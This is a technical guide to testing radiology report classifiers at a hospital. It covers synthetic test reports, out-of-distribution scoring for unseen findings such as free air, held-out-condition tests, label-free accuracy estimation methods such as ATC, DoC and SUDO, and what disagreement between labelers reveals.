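Adding one of these sentences to a real local report without free air makes a more realistic test, because the rare finding then appears beside an effusion, a chest tube and whatever else the radiologist described. Only the free-air label should change, to match the new sentence. A second version, with the sentence moved or "no" put in front of the finding, shows whether the classifier's output depends on the whole sentence or only on a single word. A clinician should check that the altered reports still make sense, because no classifier can be expected to resolve a contradiction such as "normal study" followed by free air.

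If the hospital adds each of 20 sentences to 10 reports, it has 200 tests but only 20 wordings. Recall calculated from these tests would depend mostly on which sentences the author chose. The tests are more useful for finding failures that the hospital can try to fix before it uses up any of its real cases.

A Japanese study shows how far results on synthetic reports can differ from results on real ones. In *Context-Aware Sentence Classification of Radiology Reports Using Synthetic Data*, Kikuchi, Yamagishi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to write 3,104 radiology reports. They trained eight small models on most of these reports to sort sentences into background information, positive findings, negative findings and continuations of the previous sentence. They tested the models on 100 synthetic reports and 280 real CT reports from seven hospitals.

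| | Synthetic reports | Real reports |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94–95% | 78–81% |
| Precision for positive findings | 93–96% | 90–95% |
| Recall for positive findings | 90–96% | 70–73% |

Testing only on synthetic reports would have been misleading, because the models missed at most a tenth of the sentences with positive findings in those reports but more than a quarter in real ones. Some of these errors may be less serious than they sound, because the best model labelled too many real sentences as continuations, and a positive sentence with that label is still attached to a finding. The models classified sentence types, not diseases, so these figures don't predict recall for free air.

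The real reports differed from the synthetic ones in ways that the prompt's author had not foreseen. They were shorter, averaging 224 characters rather than 359, and 43% of their sentences stated a positive finding, compared with 22% in the synthetic reports. At one hospital, radiologists referred to images with markers such as "[#1]", and every report there that caused a formatting failure contained one. The instructions to GPT-4.1 varied the radiologist's experience, the reporting style and the rarity of the disease, but did not mention such markers.

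The errors on real reports are a good source of further test sentences. Of the 10 background sentences the best model marked as positive findings, 8 were about the patient's history or condition. Of the 9 negative sentences it marked as positive, 4 contained weak negations or phrases about stability, such as "unclear" or "maintained reduction". Of the 34 continuations it marked as positive, 14 listed possible diagnoses for a finding already described.

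Reports written for the test set don't show how often each wording occurs locally, and they contain only the difficulties their author thought of. If a language model writes them, they may also overuse phrases that another language model recognises easily. The hospital should therefore exclude them when it calculates recall. They can still reveal errors that need fixing whatever the classifier's score, such as marking "free air is not seen" as positive, but a classifier that passes every written test must still be checked on real cases.

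## Flagging reports unlike the training data

A coverage audit finds unseen conditions already in a hospital's reports, but others will turn up after release. To catch these, the hospital can compute an out-of-distribution (OOD) score for every report and send those above a threshold to a person. The score should be higher for reports that are less like the training data. OOD scores are good at catching reports that plainly don't belong, such as a knee X-ray report sent to a chest classifier, but much worse at catching an unseen disease described in ordinary chest-report wording.

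### Five scores and what each needs

Two common scores use only the classifier's raw label scores, z. The *maximum softmax probability* is the probability of the likeliest label after softmax. It is high for familiar reports, so the OOD score is

1 − max p_c

*Energy* uses the same raw scores but doesn't force them to sum to one:

E = −ln Σ e^(z_c)

Energy is high when all the raw scores are low. Softmax probabilities don't show this, because subtracting the same number from every raw score leaves them unchanged. Both scores take little computation, but a commercial product may output only the final labels.

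Two other scores use the report's embedding, the list of numbers with which a neural network represents a text (768 of them in a model the size of CheXbert). The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far the embedding h is from the nearest class average. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) gives this formula for text classifiers:

min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average embedding of the training reports in class c, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how much the training embeddings vary in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training embeddings vary little. The *nearest-neighbour distance* is the distance from h to the closest training report, or to the k-th closest. It requires the embeddings of all the training reports, whereas the Mahalanobis distance requires only the class averages and Σ. The hospital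 depends on the vendor to supply the data for either method.

The *likelihood ratio* compares two language models. A language model assigns a text a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, divide the probability from a base model by the probability from the same model after fine-tuning on familiar text:

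S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

Fine-tuning raises the probability of familiar text more than that of unfamiliar text, so the ratio is higher for unfamiliar text. Computing this score requires word probabilities from both models but no labels. CheXbert doesn't produce word probabilities, so a hospital that uses it would need a separate pair of language models.

The table shows all five scores for three invented reports. The free-air report has the same raw scores as in the earlier comparison of sigmoid and softmax. Each embedding has only two numbers, with variances of 1 and 0.25 respectively. The average embedding is (4, 0) for training reports with a pneumothorax and (0, 0) for healthy ones.

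| | Pneumothorax report | Healthy report | Free-air report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores for effusion, fracture, pneumothorax | −3, −4, 3 | −4, −5, −4.5 | −3, −4, −2.5 |
| Embedding | (4.5, 0.25) | (1, 0) | (3, 1) |
| Log probability, base and fine-tuned | −95, −60 | −45, −25 | −33, −30 |
| **1 − maximum softmax probability** | 0.003 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| **Energy** | −3.0 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| **Mahalanobis distance (squared)** | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
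| **Distance to nearest training report** | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| **Log likelihood ratio** | −35 | −20 | −3 |

For the free-air report, the squared Mahalanobis distance is 1²/1 + 1²/0.25 = 5 from the pneumothorax average and 3²/1 + 1²/0.25 = 13 from the healthy average, so the score is the smaller distance, 5. The log likelihood ratio is −33 − (−30) = −3. The last three scores all rank the free-air report as the least familiar, but only because the invented embeddings and probabilities make it stand out. A real free-air report might lie among the pneumothorax reports.

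The table also shows why the fine-tuned model's probability isn't enough by itself. The free-air report is more probable than the pneumothorax report (−30 against −60) only because it is shorter. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in Meta's Llama 2, fine-tuned on newsgroup posts. When they used the plain probability to distinguish the posts from much shorter film-review sentences, the AUROC was 0.008, so it ranked them the wrong way round almost every time. With the likelihood ratio, the AUROC was 1.000.

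### How multi-label outputs complicate the scores

Energy and maximum softmax probability both rank the healthy report as less familiar than the free-air report. The classifier gives every label a low score for both reports. Any threshold low enough to flag the free-air report would also flag the healthy one.

One solution is to add a "no finding" output for healthy patients, as Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2023) did for a chest X-ray image classifier in *A knee cannot have lung disease*. But this could fail on reports labelled with the CheXpert rules, which mark "No Finding" when free air is the only abnormality. The classifier would learn to give such reports a high "no finding" score, so they would not be flagged as unfamiliar.

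Softmax can also make a report with several familiar findings look unfamiliar. If effusion and pneumothorax both have a raw score of 3, softmax splits the probability between them and the OOD score is 0.50, higher than for free air, even though the classifier found strong evidence for both labels. Using the highest raw score, or computing a separate energy ln(1 + e^z) for each label, avoids the split. With either method, though, a report that mentions both an effusion and free air looks familiar, because the effusion alone produces a high raw score.

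Mahalanobis distance normally assumes that each text belongs to one class. With 14 labels, there are too many combinations to compute an average for each. A developer can instead use one average for all training reports, or one per label, but a report with an effusion and free air may still lie close to the effusion average.

### Easy cases and hard ones

A knee report or a report in another language differs from the training data in most of its words. Researchers call such cases *far OOD*. In a *near OOD* case, such as a report of a chest disease absent from the training data, the template, the anatomy and most of the sentences are familiar. The AUROCs below, in percent, suggest how much this distinction matters. Only the first row shows results for text.

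| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Score from the classifier's output | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Other kinds of text | 93.7 | 98.8 |
| Chest X-rays | X-rays of other body parts | 72.6 | 98.2 |
| Photos of 26 common skin conditions | Photos of rarer skin conditions | 72.1 | 68.1 |

The text figures come from *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022), which tested a BERT classifier. The X-ray figures come from Wollek and colleagues, who used the highest raw score as the output-based score, and the skin figures from Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*. The networks also differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, the Mahalanobis distance detected images of the wrong body part almost perfectly but did worse than the classifier's own confidence at detecting unseen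 skin diseases. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, describes this pattern as common.

The likelihood ratio also does worse on near cases. With Llama 2, Zhang and colleagues reached an AUROC of 1.000 on all three of their far tests. Its best result was 0.917 on CLINC150, a set of requests to a voice assistant, including some it doesn't support. The Mahalanobis distance reached 0.982 on CLINC150, and *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) found that its advantage over maximum softmax probability was clearest on this dataset.

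That result may not carry over to chest reports. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Mahalanobis distance benefited from CLINC150's 150 labels, because a classifier must represent requests in detail to separate that many kinds. On a dataset with only five familiar labels, the likelihood ratio did slightly better. A chest classifier with 14 labels is closer to that dataset than to CLINC150.

### One unfamiliar sentence among familiar ones

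Averaging a report's sentence embeddings can hide one unusual sentence. Suppose a report has nine ordinary sentences, whose embeddings lie at zero, and one about free air, whose embedding lies 5 units away. The average moves by only 0.5, which may be no more than the normal variation between reports. With 19 ordinary sentences instead of nine, it moves by 0.25.

Averaging can even remove a difference completely. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each familiar text has one token (a word or part of a word) at about (1, 1) and one at about (−1, −1). Each unfamiliar text has tokens at about (−1, 1) and (1, −1). None of the unfamiliar tokens resembles a familiar one, but both kinds of text average (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

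AP-OOD, their method, replaces the plain average with several weighted ones. It learns a set of vectors w, and for each vector it gives more weight to the tokens that match it:

d² = Σ_j [w_jᵀ Z softmax(β Zᵀ w_j) − w_jᵀ Z̃ softmax(β Z̃ᵀ w_j)]²

Z contains the token embeddings of the new text, and Z̃ contains those of all the training texts. Each term compares a weighted average for the new text with the corresponding average for the training data. β controls how strongly the weighting favours matching tokens. At β = 0 all tokens count equally, and if there are also as many vectors as embedding dimensions, the formula becomes the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. Training makes d² small on familiar texts, and an extra term in the loss stops the vectors from shrinking to zero.

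Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on a model that summarises BBC news articles and on one that translates English into French. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar texts each method missed when the threshold was set to flag 5% of familiar texts. All four methods used embeddings of the input text. Deep SVDD trains a network to map familiar texts close to a single point.

| Method | Summarisation, average of four sources | CNN and Daily Mail articles only | Translation, average of eight sources |
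|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 39.7 | 92.2 | 80.5 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 60.6 | 99.4 | 80.3 |
| Deep SVDD | 27.8 | 74.2 | 83.1 |
| AP-OOD | 4.7 | 12.9 | 75.3 |

The improvement on summarisation is very large, especially for CNN and Daily Mail articles, which are more like the BBC's than texts from the other sources, such as Reddit posts and chat dialogues. On translation, AP-OOD still missed most of the unfamiliar texts, including 62% of the medical ones. When the methods used the model's output instead, AP-OOD's average miss rate was 70.4%, compared with 77.1% for the best earlier score.

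Neither test included a text that was familiar except for one sentence. A Reddit post differs from a BBC article throughout, so the results don't show whether AP-OOD would find one sentence about free air. Hofmann and colleagues say it is unclear how well results on particular datasets predict detection in general.

A hospital could also score each sentence separately and flag a report if its highest sentence score passes the threshold. The unfamiliar sentence then keeps its full distance of 5, and the reviewer can see which sentence caused the flag. *Reverse Probing* (2026) argues for this kind of detail in clinical summaries, where unsupported statements are sparse and a single score per paragraph can't locate them.

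If one sentence passing the threshold is enough to flag a report, each extra sentence raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose each familiar sentence independently has a 1% chance of passing. A report of ten familiar sentences then has a 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, chance of being flagged. At 10% per sentence, that rises to 65%. The hospital therefore has to set the threshold using the false-alarm rate for whole reports.

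Sentence scores can also miss free air. The training reports probably include many sentences like "No free air under the diaphragm", whose embedding may be very close to that of "Free air under the diaphragm". If so, the sentence reporting this dangerous finding will look familiar even when scored by itself.

### What tests on clinical text have found

Searches of PubMed and preprints found no test of an OOD score on radiology reports, though one may exist elsewhere. Papers on report classifiers use "out-of-distribution", but Yu and colleagues, for example, use it to describe accuracy on other datasets rather than the flagging of reports. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) notes that researchers have studied the rejection of unknown classes less in text than in images.

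The closest evidence comes from short descriptions of patients' symptoms. In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) had small open language models choose a diagnosis from a fixed list, then gave them clinically plausible descriptions of conditions that weren't on the list. One test used a list of six diagnoses, including arthritis, asthma and dengue, and new descriptions of problems such as migraine and stomach complaints. The other used a list of three mouth conditions, one of them cancer, and new descriptions of other dental problems, such as loose dentures and bleeding gums.

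They measured uncertainty as entropy, −Σ p log₂ p. Entropy is zero if one diagnosis has all the probability, and highest if all diagnoses are equally likely. The maximum is 2.58 bits (log₂ 6) for six diagnoses and 1.58 bits (log₂ 3) for three. An ideal method would come close to the maximum on every description that fits none of the diagnoses.

The main method, M-SMC, picks a diagnosis at random, has the language model write a description of a patient with that diagnosis, and compares the embedding of this description with the embedding of the real description. If the two are similar enough, it keeps the diagnosis. It then repeats the process with stricter limits, favouring diagnoses it kept before. The final probability of each diagnosis is its weighted share of those kept. A second version, D-SMC, simulates mixtures of diagnoses instead. The table gives the range of average entropies across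 four language models.

| Method | Six diagnoses (maximum 2.58 bits) | Three mouth conditions (maximum 1.58 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| M-SMC | 2.5 | 0.9–1.5 |
| D-SMC | 1.5–1.8 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Raw logits (softmax over the answer options) | 1.0–2.1 | 0.3–1.5 |
| Confidence the model states in words | 0.7–1.2 | 0.2–1.2 |

High entropy can flag unfamiliar descriptions only if entropy is low on familiar ones. In the six-diagnosis test, M-SMC averaged 0.06 to 0.10 bits on familiar descriptions for three of the four models, far below its average on unfamiliar ones. The raw logits averaged 0.53 to 0.72 bits on familiar descriptions and 1.0 to 1.1 on unfamiliar ones. The entropy of the models' stated confidence barely differed between the two, and for Qwen2.5 it was slightly higher on familiar descriptions (1.3 bits against 1.2).

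These results are promising, but they are averages. Sharma and colleagues don't report what share of the unfamiliar descriptions a threshold would catch, or how many familiar ones it would flag. Migraine is also fairly easy to tell from arthritis or dengue. In the test on mouth conditions, where the new descriptions were closer to the familiar ones, M-SMC averaged only 0.9 out of a possible 1.58 bits with one model.

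The method also assumes one diagnosis per patient, so it would need changes for reports with several findings. The paper's simulations took 15 to 25 seconds per patient. At that rate, the example hospital's 50,000 reports would take roughly 9 to 14 days of computing a year, which is reasonable if the hospital finds that the method works on its reports.

### Testing with conditions left out of training

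Developers can test whether a score detects new diseases before any appear. In a *held-out-condition test*, the developer removes all reports of a known condition from the training data, retrains the classifier without that label, and checks whether the score flags them. *Open Set Medical Diagnosis* (2019) describes this kind of test for remote diagnosis, where a program should recognise selected diseases and answer "none of the above" for the rest, including some that appear only at test time.

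The result depends largely on which conditions the developer holds out. Knee reports are useful as a basic check, but a score that flags them may still miss free air. The held-out conditions should resemble familiar ones as closely as the hospital's dangerous unseen conditions do. Pneumothorax is a reasonable stand-in for free air because both are air in the wrong place and radiologists often rule them out in the same routine phrases. For the rare lung disease, the developer could hold out lung fibrosis.

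The developer should remove every report that says the condition is present, rather than removing only the label. If reports of pneumothorax stay in the training data without the label, the classifier will learn to classify them as normal. The developer should keep reports that say "no pneumothorax", because the training data for a classifier without a free-air label will also contain reports that say "no free air".

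The dermatology study is a good model for the rest of the test. Roy and colleagues treated the 26 skin conditions with at least 100 cases as familiar and divided the other 199 into three groups, for training, tuning and testing. The groups shared no conditions or patients and had a similar mix of clinical risk. A developer who tunes a threshold on the same conditions used for testing will overestimate performance. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2023) reports that, for chest X-rays, the best network layer for computing the distance depends on what is unfamiliar in the image.

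The developer should report a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for each held-out condition, since an average could hide a complete failure on one of them. The false-alarm rate is measured on ordinary local reports, and it can differ between conditions because the classifier has to be retrained for each one. The results might look like this, with invented figures.

| Held-out condition | Detected (95% interval) | False alarms on ordinary reports |
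|---|---|---|
| Knee reports (basic check) | 59 of 60: 98% (91–100%) | 10% |
| Lung fibrosis | 33 of 60: 55% (42–67%) | 9% |
| Pneumothorax | 24 of 60: 40% (29–53%) | 11% |

It helps to calculate the detection rate separately for reports where the held-out condition is the only finding and reports that also contain familiar findings. Familiar findings can make the held-out condition harder to detect, but a report with no other finding may go out labeled normal if it isn't flagged.

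With a prompted language model, the developer can remove the condition from the prompt but not from what the model learned in training. The test then shows how the model handles a finding that isn't on its list, but not how it would handle a truly new disease. Hofmann and colleagues point out that it is hard even to say what a large language model's training distribution is, because companies keep the data private and train in several phases.

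### Ninety-five cases among 5,085 flags

One condition is present in 0.2% of the example hospital's reports. Suppose a score detects 95% of those reports with a false-alarm rate of 10%, which is far better than in the invented table. In a year, it flags 95 of the 100 true cases and 4,990 of the other 49,900 reports. Only 1.9% of these 5,085 flags, about 14 a day, are true cases. For half the flags to be true cases, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.19%.

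A reviewer who spends a minute on each flag needs about 85 hours a year, or roughly 54 minutes per case found. This may be worthwhile for free air, but the keyword search in the test-set example found 80 of 100 cases among only 1,000 reports. An OOD score is more useful for conditions that nobody thought to search for, but the hospital can't know its detection rate for them in advance.

Real scores may be much worse than this. In the dermatology study, the best single method had a false-positive rate of 66% at a true-positive rate of 95%. If a score for reports did no better, the example hospital would have to review about 33,000 reports a year to find its 95 cases.

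Many of the false alarms would also be correct in the sense that the report does contain an unseen finding. If the example hospital's reports are like the Boston ones, about 21,500 of them a year contain a finding that CheXpert's labels don't cover. A perfect detector of unseen findings would flag them all, mostly for things like worn spines. The hospital wants only the reports with dangerous findings, and an OOD score doesn't measure danger. A second step, such as a language model that reads the flagged sentences and sorts them by urgency, could reduce the work, but it would need its own test on local reports.

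### Whether the scores measure the right thing

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better formulas won't solve these problems. Scores based on a classifier's output measure whether the classifier is unsure which of its labels fits, and scores based on embeddings measure whether an input is far from the training data in the features the classifier learned. According to the paper, neither shows whether the input comes from a different distribution.

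Researchers trained an image network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could detect dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training hadn't required the features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the network hadn't learned them. For the same reason, a report classifier with a pneumothorax label but no free-air label may never learn the difference between air beside the lung and air under the diaphragm.

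The scores also flag familiar inputs that are ambiguous. When Li and colleagues used output-based scores to distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar images containing several objects, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Similarly, a radiology report could be flagged because it says "cannot exclude pneumothorax", even though the phrase is common.

One text experiment used a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on familiar sentence pairs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of those pairs, scores based on the classifier's output failed to flag at least 92% of the pairs from two other datasets. One of these, SNLI, uses the same three labels, so the classifier may have labelled many of its pairs correctly.

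Even a perfect measure of unfamiliarity wouldn't measure error. A classifier may correctly label a report that looks very unfamiliar because it uses a new template, and it can also mislabel familiar reports. M-SMC made 12 errors on the familiar mouth conditions, each time classifying mouth cancer as a mucocele, a harmless cyst. It gave the wrong answer a probability of 89% on average, so an entropy threshold would have missed most or all of these errors. Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether the goal is to detect changed data or to handle it correctly. For differences in wording between hospitals, handling them correctly is usually the better goal.

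One way to flag unfamiliar reports is to train the classifier on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues added an "unfamiliar" class, made up of cups and skyscrapers, to a network that recognised keyboards and porcupines. The network then flagged bottles and cans as unfamiliar, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice. The dermatology results are more encouraging. Training on 68 rare skin conditions, each with its own output, raised the AUROC on 65 other rare conditions from 72.1% to 79.4%. Rare skin conditions presumably have more in common than cups and hamsters do, and the same may be true of rare chest findings.

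This kind of training has to be balanced against accuracy on familiar cases. When Roy and colleagues gave too much weight to separating common from rare conditions, accuracy on the common ones fell to 50.5%, compared with 74.0% at the best setting. Li and colleagues found that a related method, training a network to be uncertain on unfamiliar images, cut its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. The equivalent in a report classifier would be worse performance on reports from other hospitals.

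Another reply is that larger models, trained on more varied data, learn features that smaller ones lack. Li and colleagues accept that this helps, but even with the largest image model they tested, a simple classifier trained directly on both familiar and unfamiliar images fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC, and the ordinary scores did worse. A ceiling of about 0.95 would still be useful, so the approach seems slow to improve but not hopeless.

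Some developers instead measure how much several separately trained models disagree. Li and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that this could miss unfamiliar inputs. Models trained on unlimited data on cats and dogs would all agree with one another, but they might also agree when given an airplane, which is neither.

A likelihood ratio is a better test for unfamiliar reports than probability alone. Li and colleagues argue that a text's probability under a model of familiar data doesn't show whether the text is more likely to come from somewhere else. That requires the ratio of its probability in unfamiliar data to its probability in familiar data. Zhang and colleagues estimate this ratio by using the base model to represent unfamiliar data, so their method depends on how well that model represents the unfamiliar texts that arrive after deployment.

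In their spam tests on text messages, the ratio from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had an AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.960 for the plain probability. The ratio probably did worse because spammers misspell words on purpose and the base model represents normal language. Fine-tuning the base model on spam raised the ratio's AUROC to 1.000. A general language model probably also represents chest reports that state an unseen disease poorly. Fine-tuning it on reports of many rare diseases might work better, and a developer could check this with a held-out-condition test.

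For now, the example hospital can check the examination type recorded with each report, then use an OOD score to stop knee reports, foreign-language reports and garbled text from reaching the classifier. It should keep using the phrase search for free air, and it shouldn't treat a low OOD score as evidence that a report's labels are correct.

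## Estimating accuracy without local labels and choosing when to abstain

Without reference labels, a hospital can estimate a classifier's accuracy on its own reports from the classifier's confidence. In published tests, these estimates are often within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. But they don't detect confident errors, and a classifier may be very confident when it labels an unseen condition as normal. Abstention, in which a classifier passes low-confidence reports to a person, also misses these errors.

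### Predicting accuracy from confidence

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method called *average thresholded confidence* (ATC). The developer starts with a validation set of labelled reports kept out of training. Suppose the classifier is right on 90% of them. The developer sets a threshold at the confidence level that the other 10% would fill if the reports were ranked from least to most confident, for example 0.7. The hospital then runs the classifier on its own reports, and if 25% of them fall below 0.7, the predicted accuracy is 75%. The method works if the share of reports below the threshold matches the error rate at both hospitals, even if those reports aren't the ones with errors.

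Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, use the *difference of confidences* (DoC):

predicted accuracy = validation accuracy − (average validation confidence − average local confidence)

If validation accuracy is 90% and average confidence falls from 95% to 83%, the predicted accuracy is 78%. Average confidence alone would give 83%, which is probably too high because neural networks tend to be overconfident. DoC corrects for this if the classifier is equally overconfident at both hospitals. (Garg and colleagues print the DoC formula with its sign reversed, so anyone who implements it should use the version above.)

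The table shows how far Garg and colleagues' estimates were from the true accuracy, in percentage points. The two-copies method trains the same model twice and estimates the error rate as the share of cases on which the copies disagree.

| Test data | Average confidence | DoC | Two copies | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Online comments | 11.0 | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
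| Images of living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Images of living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC did best in every row, but its error nearly tripled when the images showed new subtypes of the familiar classes. A hospital would face a similar problem if a classifier with a fracture label were used on kinds of fracture missing from its training data.

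Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure for a rare label. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) tested label-free estimates on three image classification tasks, one using skin images from seven other collections. Existing methods were off by an average of 6.6 points for accuracy, 20.4 for sensitivity and 31.2 for precision. Calibrating each class separately reduced these errors to 5.8, 15.0 and 27.0 points. If the estimated sensitivity is 80%, the true value could still easily be 65% or 95%, so the estimate isn't much use for deciding whether to rely on an alert. Calibrating by class also requires validation cases of each class, and a rare label has few or none.

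### Predicting accuracy from agreement

The two-copies method did badly on text, but there is a more careful way to use agreement. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a pattern among neural networks trained for the same task. When their accuracies on familiar and new data lie along a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree usually lie along the same line. Measuring agreement doesn't require labels, so a developer can find the line from agreement and use it to predict accuracy:

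Φ⁻¹(local accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(validation accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, and using it makes the points fit a straight line better. If a = 1 and b = −0.5, a validation accuracy of 90% corresponds to a local accuracy of 78%.

The method fails if the networks make the same mistakes, because they then agree too often. This is a particular risk with copies of one pretrained language model. According to *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), copies that differ only in the order or selection of their training examples agree too much on new data. Giving each copy's output layer different random starting values works better. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, this reduced the average relative error of the estimates from about 15% to 12%.

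The pattern is absent from some datasets, such as Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. In such cases the agreement rates don't form a line either, so the developer can see that the method doesn't apply. The pattern is specific to neural networks, so the method isn't suitable for rule-based tools such as the CheXpert labeler.

### Testing groups of predictions with SUDO

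*A framework for evaluating clinical artificial intelligence systems without ground-truth annotations* (Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SUDO (pseudo-label discrepancy), a method that estimates which ranges of a classifier's probabilities are reliable.

Suppose a hospital wants to check a pneumonia classifier. It sorts its reports into ten groups by the classifier's probability. Starting with one group, it temporarily labels every report positive and trains a small classifier to distinguish them from known negative reports in the developer's data. It then labels the same reports negative and trains a second small classifier to distinguish them from known positive reports. Finally, it tests both small classifiers on labelled reports that neither has seen.

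If nearly all the reports in the group describe pneumonia, the first small classifier will have a high AUROC, perhaps 0.90. The second will be close to 0.50, because it was trained to separate pneumonia reports from other pneumonia reports. The difference, 0.40, is the SUDO value. If both score 0.70, the difference is zero, which means the group mixes reports with and without pneumonia, and the hospital shouldn't rely on the classifier's labels for that group.

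Kiyasseh and colleagues tested SUDO on notes from American cancer clinics, using a classifier that sorted patients by how well they could carry out daily activities. On labelled notes, SUDO values correlated at 0.95 with the true share of less able patients in each group. This was an easy test because the notes resembled the training data.

They also applied SUDO to unlabelled notes. It put 12,603 patients in a reliable "more able" group, 552 in a reliable "less able" group and 3,729 in an uncertain one. Median survival was 1.87 years in the "more able" group and 0.68 years in the "less able" group. For patients with known labels, the corresponding medians were 2.07 and 0.95 years. This supports the grouping only indirectly, because survival also depends on cancer type and treatment.

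In a simulation, SUDO still worked when the new data included a class missing from training, and the correlation stayed above 0.87. But the new class had as many cases as each of the two familiar ones. A condition present in 0.2% of reports would barely change the mixture in any group, so SUDO would probably not reveal it.

SUDO may be more useful for choosing between products. Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, used it to rank six image models for detecting pneumonia on X-rays from a new hospital. They trained an output layer for each model on one of three source datasets. For each source, SUDO's ranking correlated at 0.943 with the true ranking, which with six models means two adjacent models were swapped. Ranking the models by their performance on the source data did about as well,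 with correlations of 1.000, 0.943 and 0.829. SUDO had a clearer advantage when labels were scarce. With 50 labelled test images from CheXpert, its average correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.71 for the simpler ranking.

### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of change. An invented example shows why. On 1,000 validation reports, a classifier gives these results for fracture:

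| | Fracture | No fracture |
|---|---|---|
| Marked | 160 | 40 |
| Not marked | 40 | 760 |

At a new hospital, the classifier marks 65 of 1,000 reports. If a marked report is as likely to describe a fracture as before, 80% of the marks are correct, or 52 of the 65. If instead only the prevalence has changed, which is called label shift, sensitivity is still 80% and specificity 95%, which implies a prevalence of 2%. The classifier has then marked 16 of 20 fractures and 49 of the 980 other reports, so only about 25% of its marks are correct.

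The same 65 marks fit both explanations. Overall accuracy is about 94% or 95%, but precision is 80% under one explanation and 25% under the other. The hospital needs outside information, such as how many fractures it normally sees, to decide which explanation is more plausible.

According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), most methods assume that the relation between the input and its correct label stays the same. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed if the data can change arbitrarily.

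An unseen condition breaks these assumptions and can even raise the predicted accuracy. Suppose 50 of 1,000 local reports describe a new lung disease, and the classifier confidently labels them all as normal. It is still 90% accurate on the other 950 reports, so 855 are right and 95 fall below the ATC threshold. Since those 95 are 9.5% of all the reports, ATC predicts an accuracy of 90.5%, but the true accuracy is 85.5%. DoC would make the same kind of error, because the 50 very confident answers raise the average confidence.

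Published tests mostly leave out cases where the label set differs between sites. Guillory and colleagues scored their method only on classes that appeared in both datasets, and *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) still assumes that both sites use the same label set. A hospital therefore can't treat a prediction of steady accuracy as evidence that the classifier is safe, though a predicted drop is a good reason to investigate.

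### When two tools disagree

If two classifiers give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 4% of reports, their error rates must add up to at least 4%, so the worse one is wrong on at least 2%. Disagreement doesn't give an upper limit on their error rates, because both may be wrong on any number of the reports where they agree.

The MIMIC-CXR labels are a real example. Johnson and colleagues ran two rule-based tools, the CheXpert labeler and NegBio, on the Boston reports and counted the studies on which the tools disagreed. The table shows this count as a share of the studies for which the tools found a mention. The last column gives the precision of the mention search in the 687 reports that a radiologist labelled.

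| Label | Studies with a mention | Disagreements | Precision of the mention search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 87,272 | 1.9% | 97% |
| Fracture | 5,831 | 15.2% | 87% |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 21,837 | 1.2% | 38% |

For fracture, the disagreements between NegBio and CheXpert are informative, so a reader with limited time could start with the 884 disputed reports. Negation may explain some of the disagreements. In the hand-labelled reports, NegBio recognised three of the eight cases where radiologists had ruled out a fracture, while CheXpert recognised none.

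NegBio and CheXpert agreed almost every time on enlarged cardiomediastinum, yet most of the mentions they found were wrong. Johnson and colleagues had given NegBio the CheXpert phrase list, so both tools searched for the same words and made the same errors. Neither tool has a phrase for free air, so both would also label a report that mentions only free air as "No Finding". In the hand-labelled sample, which contained many abnormal reports, the radiologist agreed with only 38% of the "No Finding" labels.

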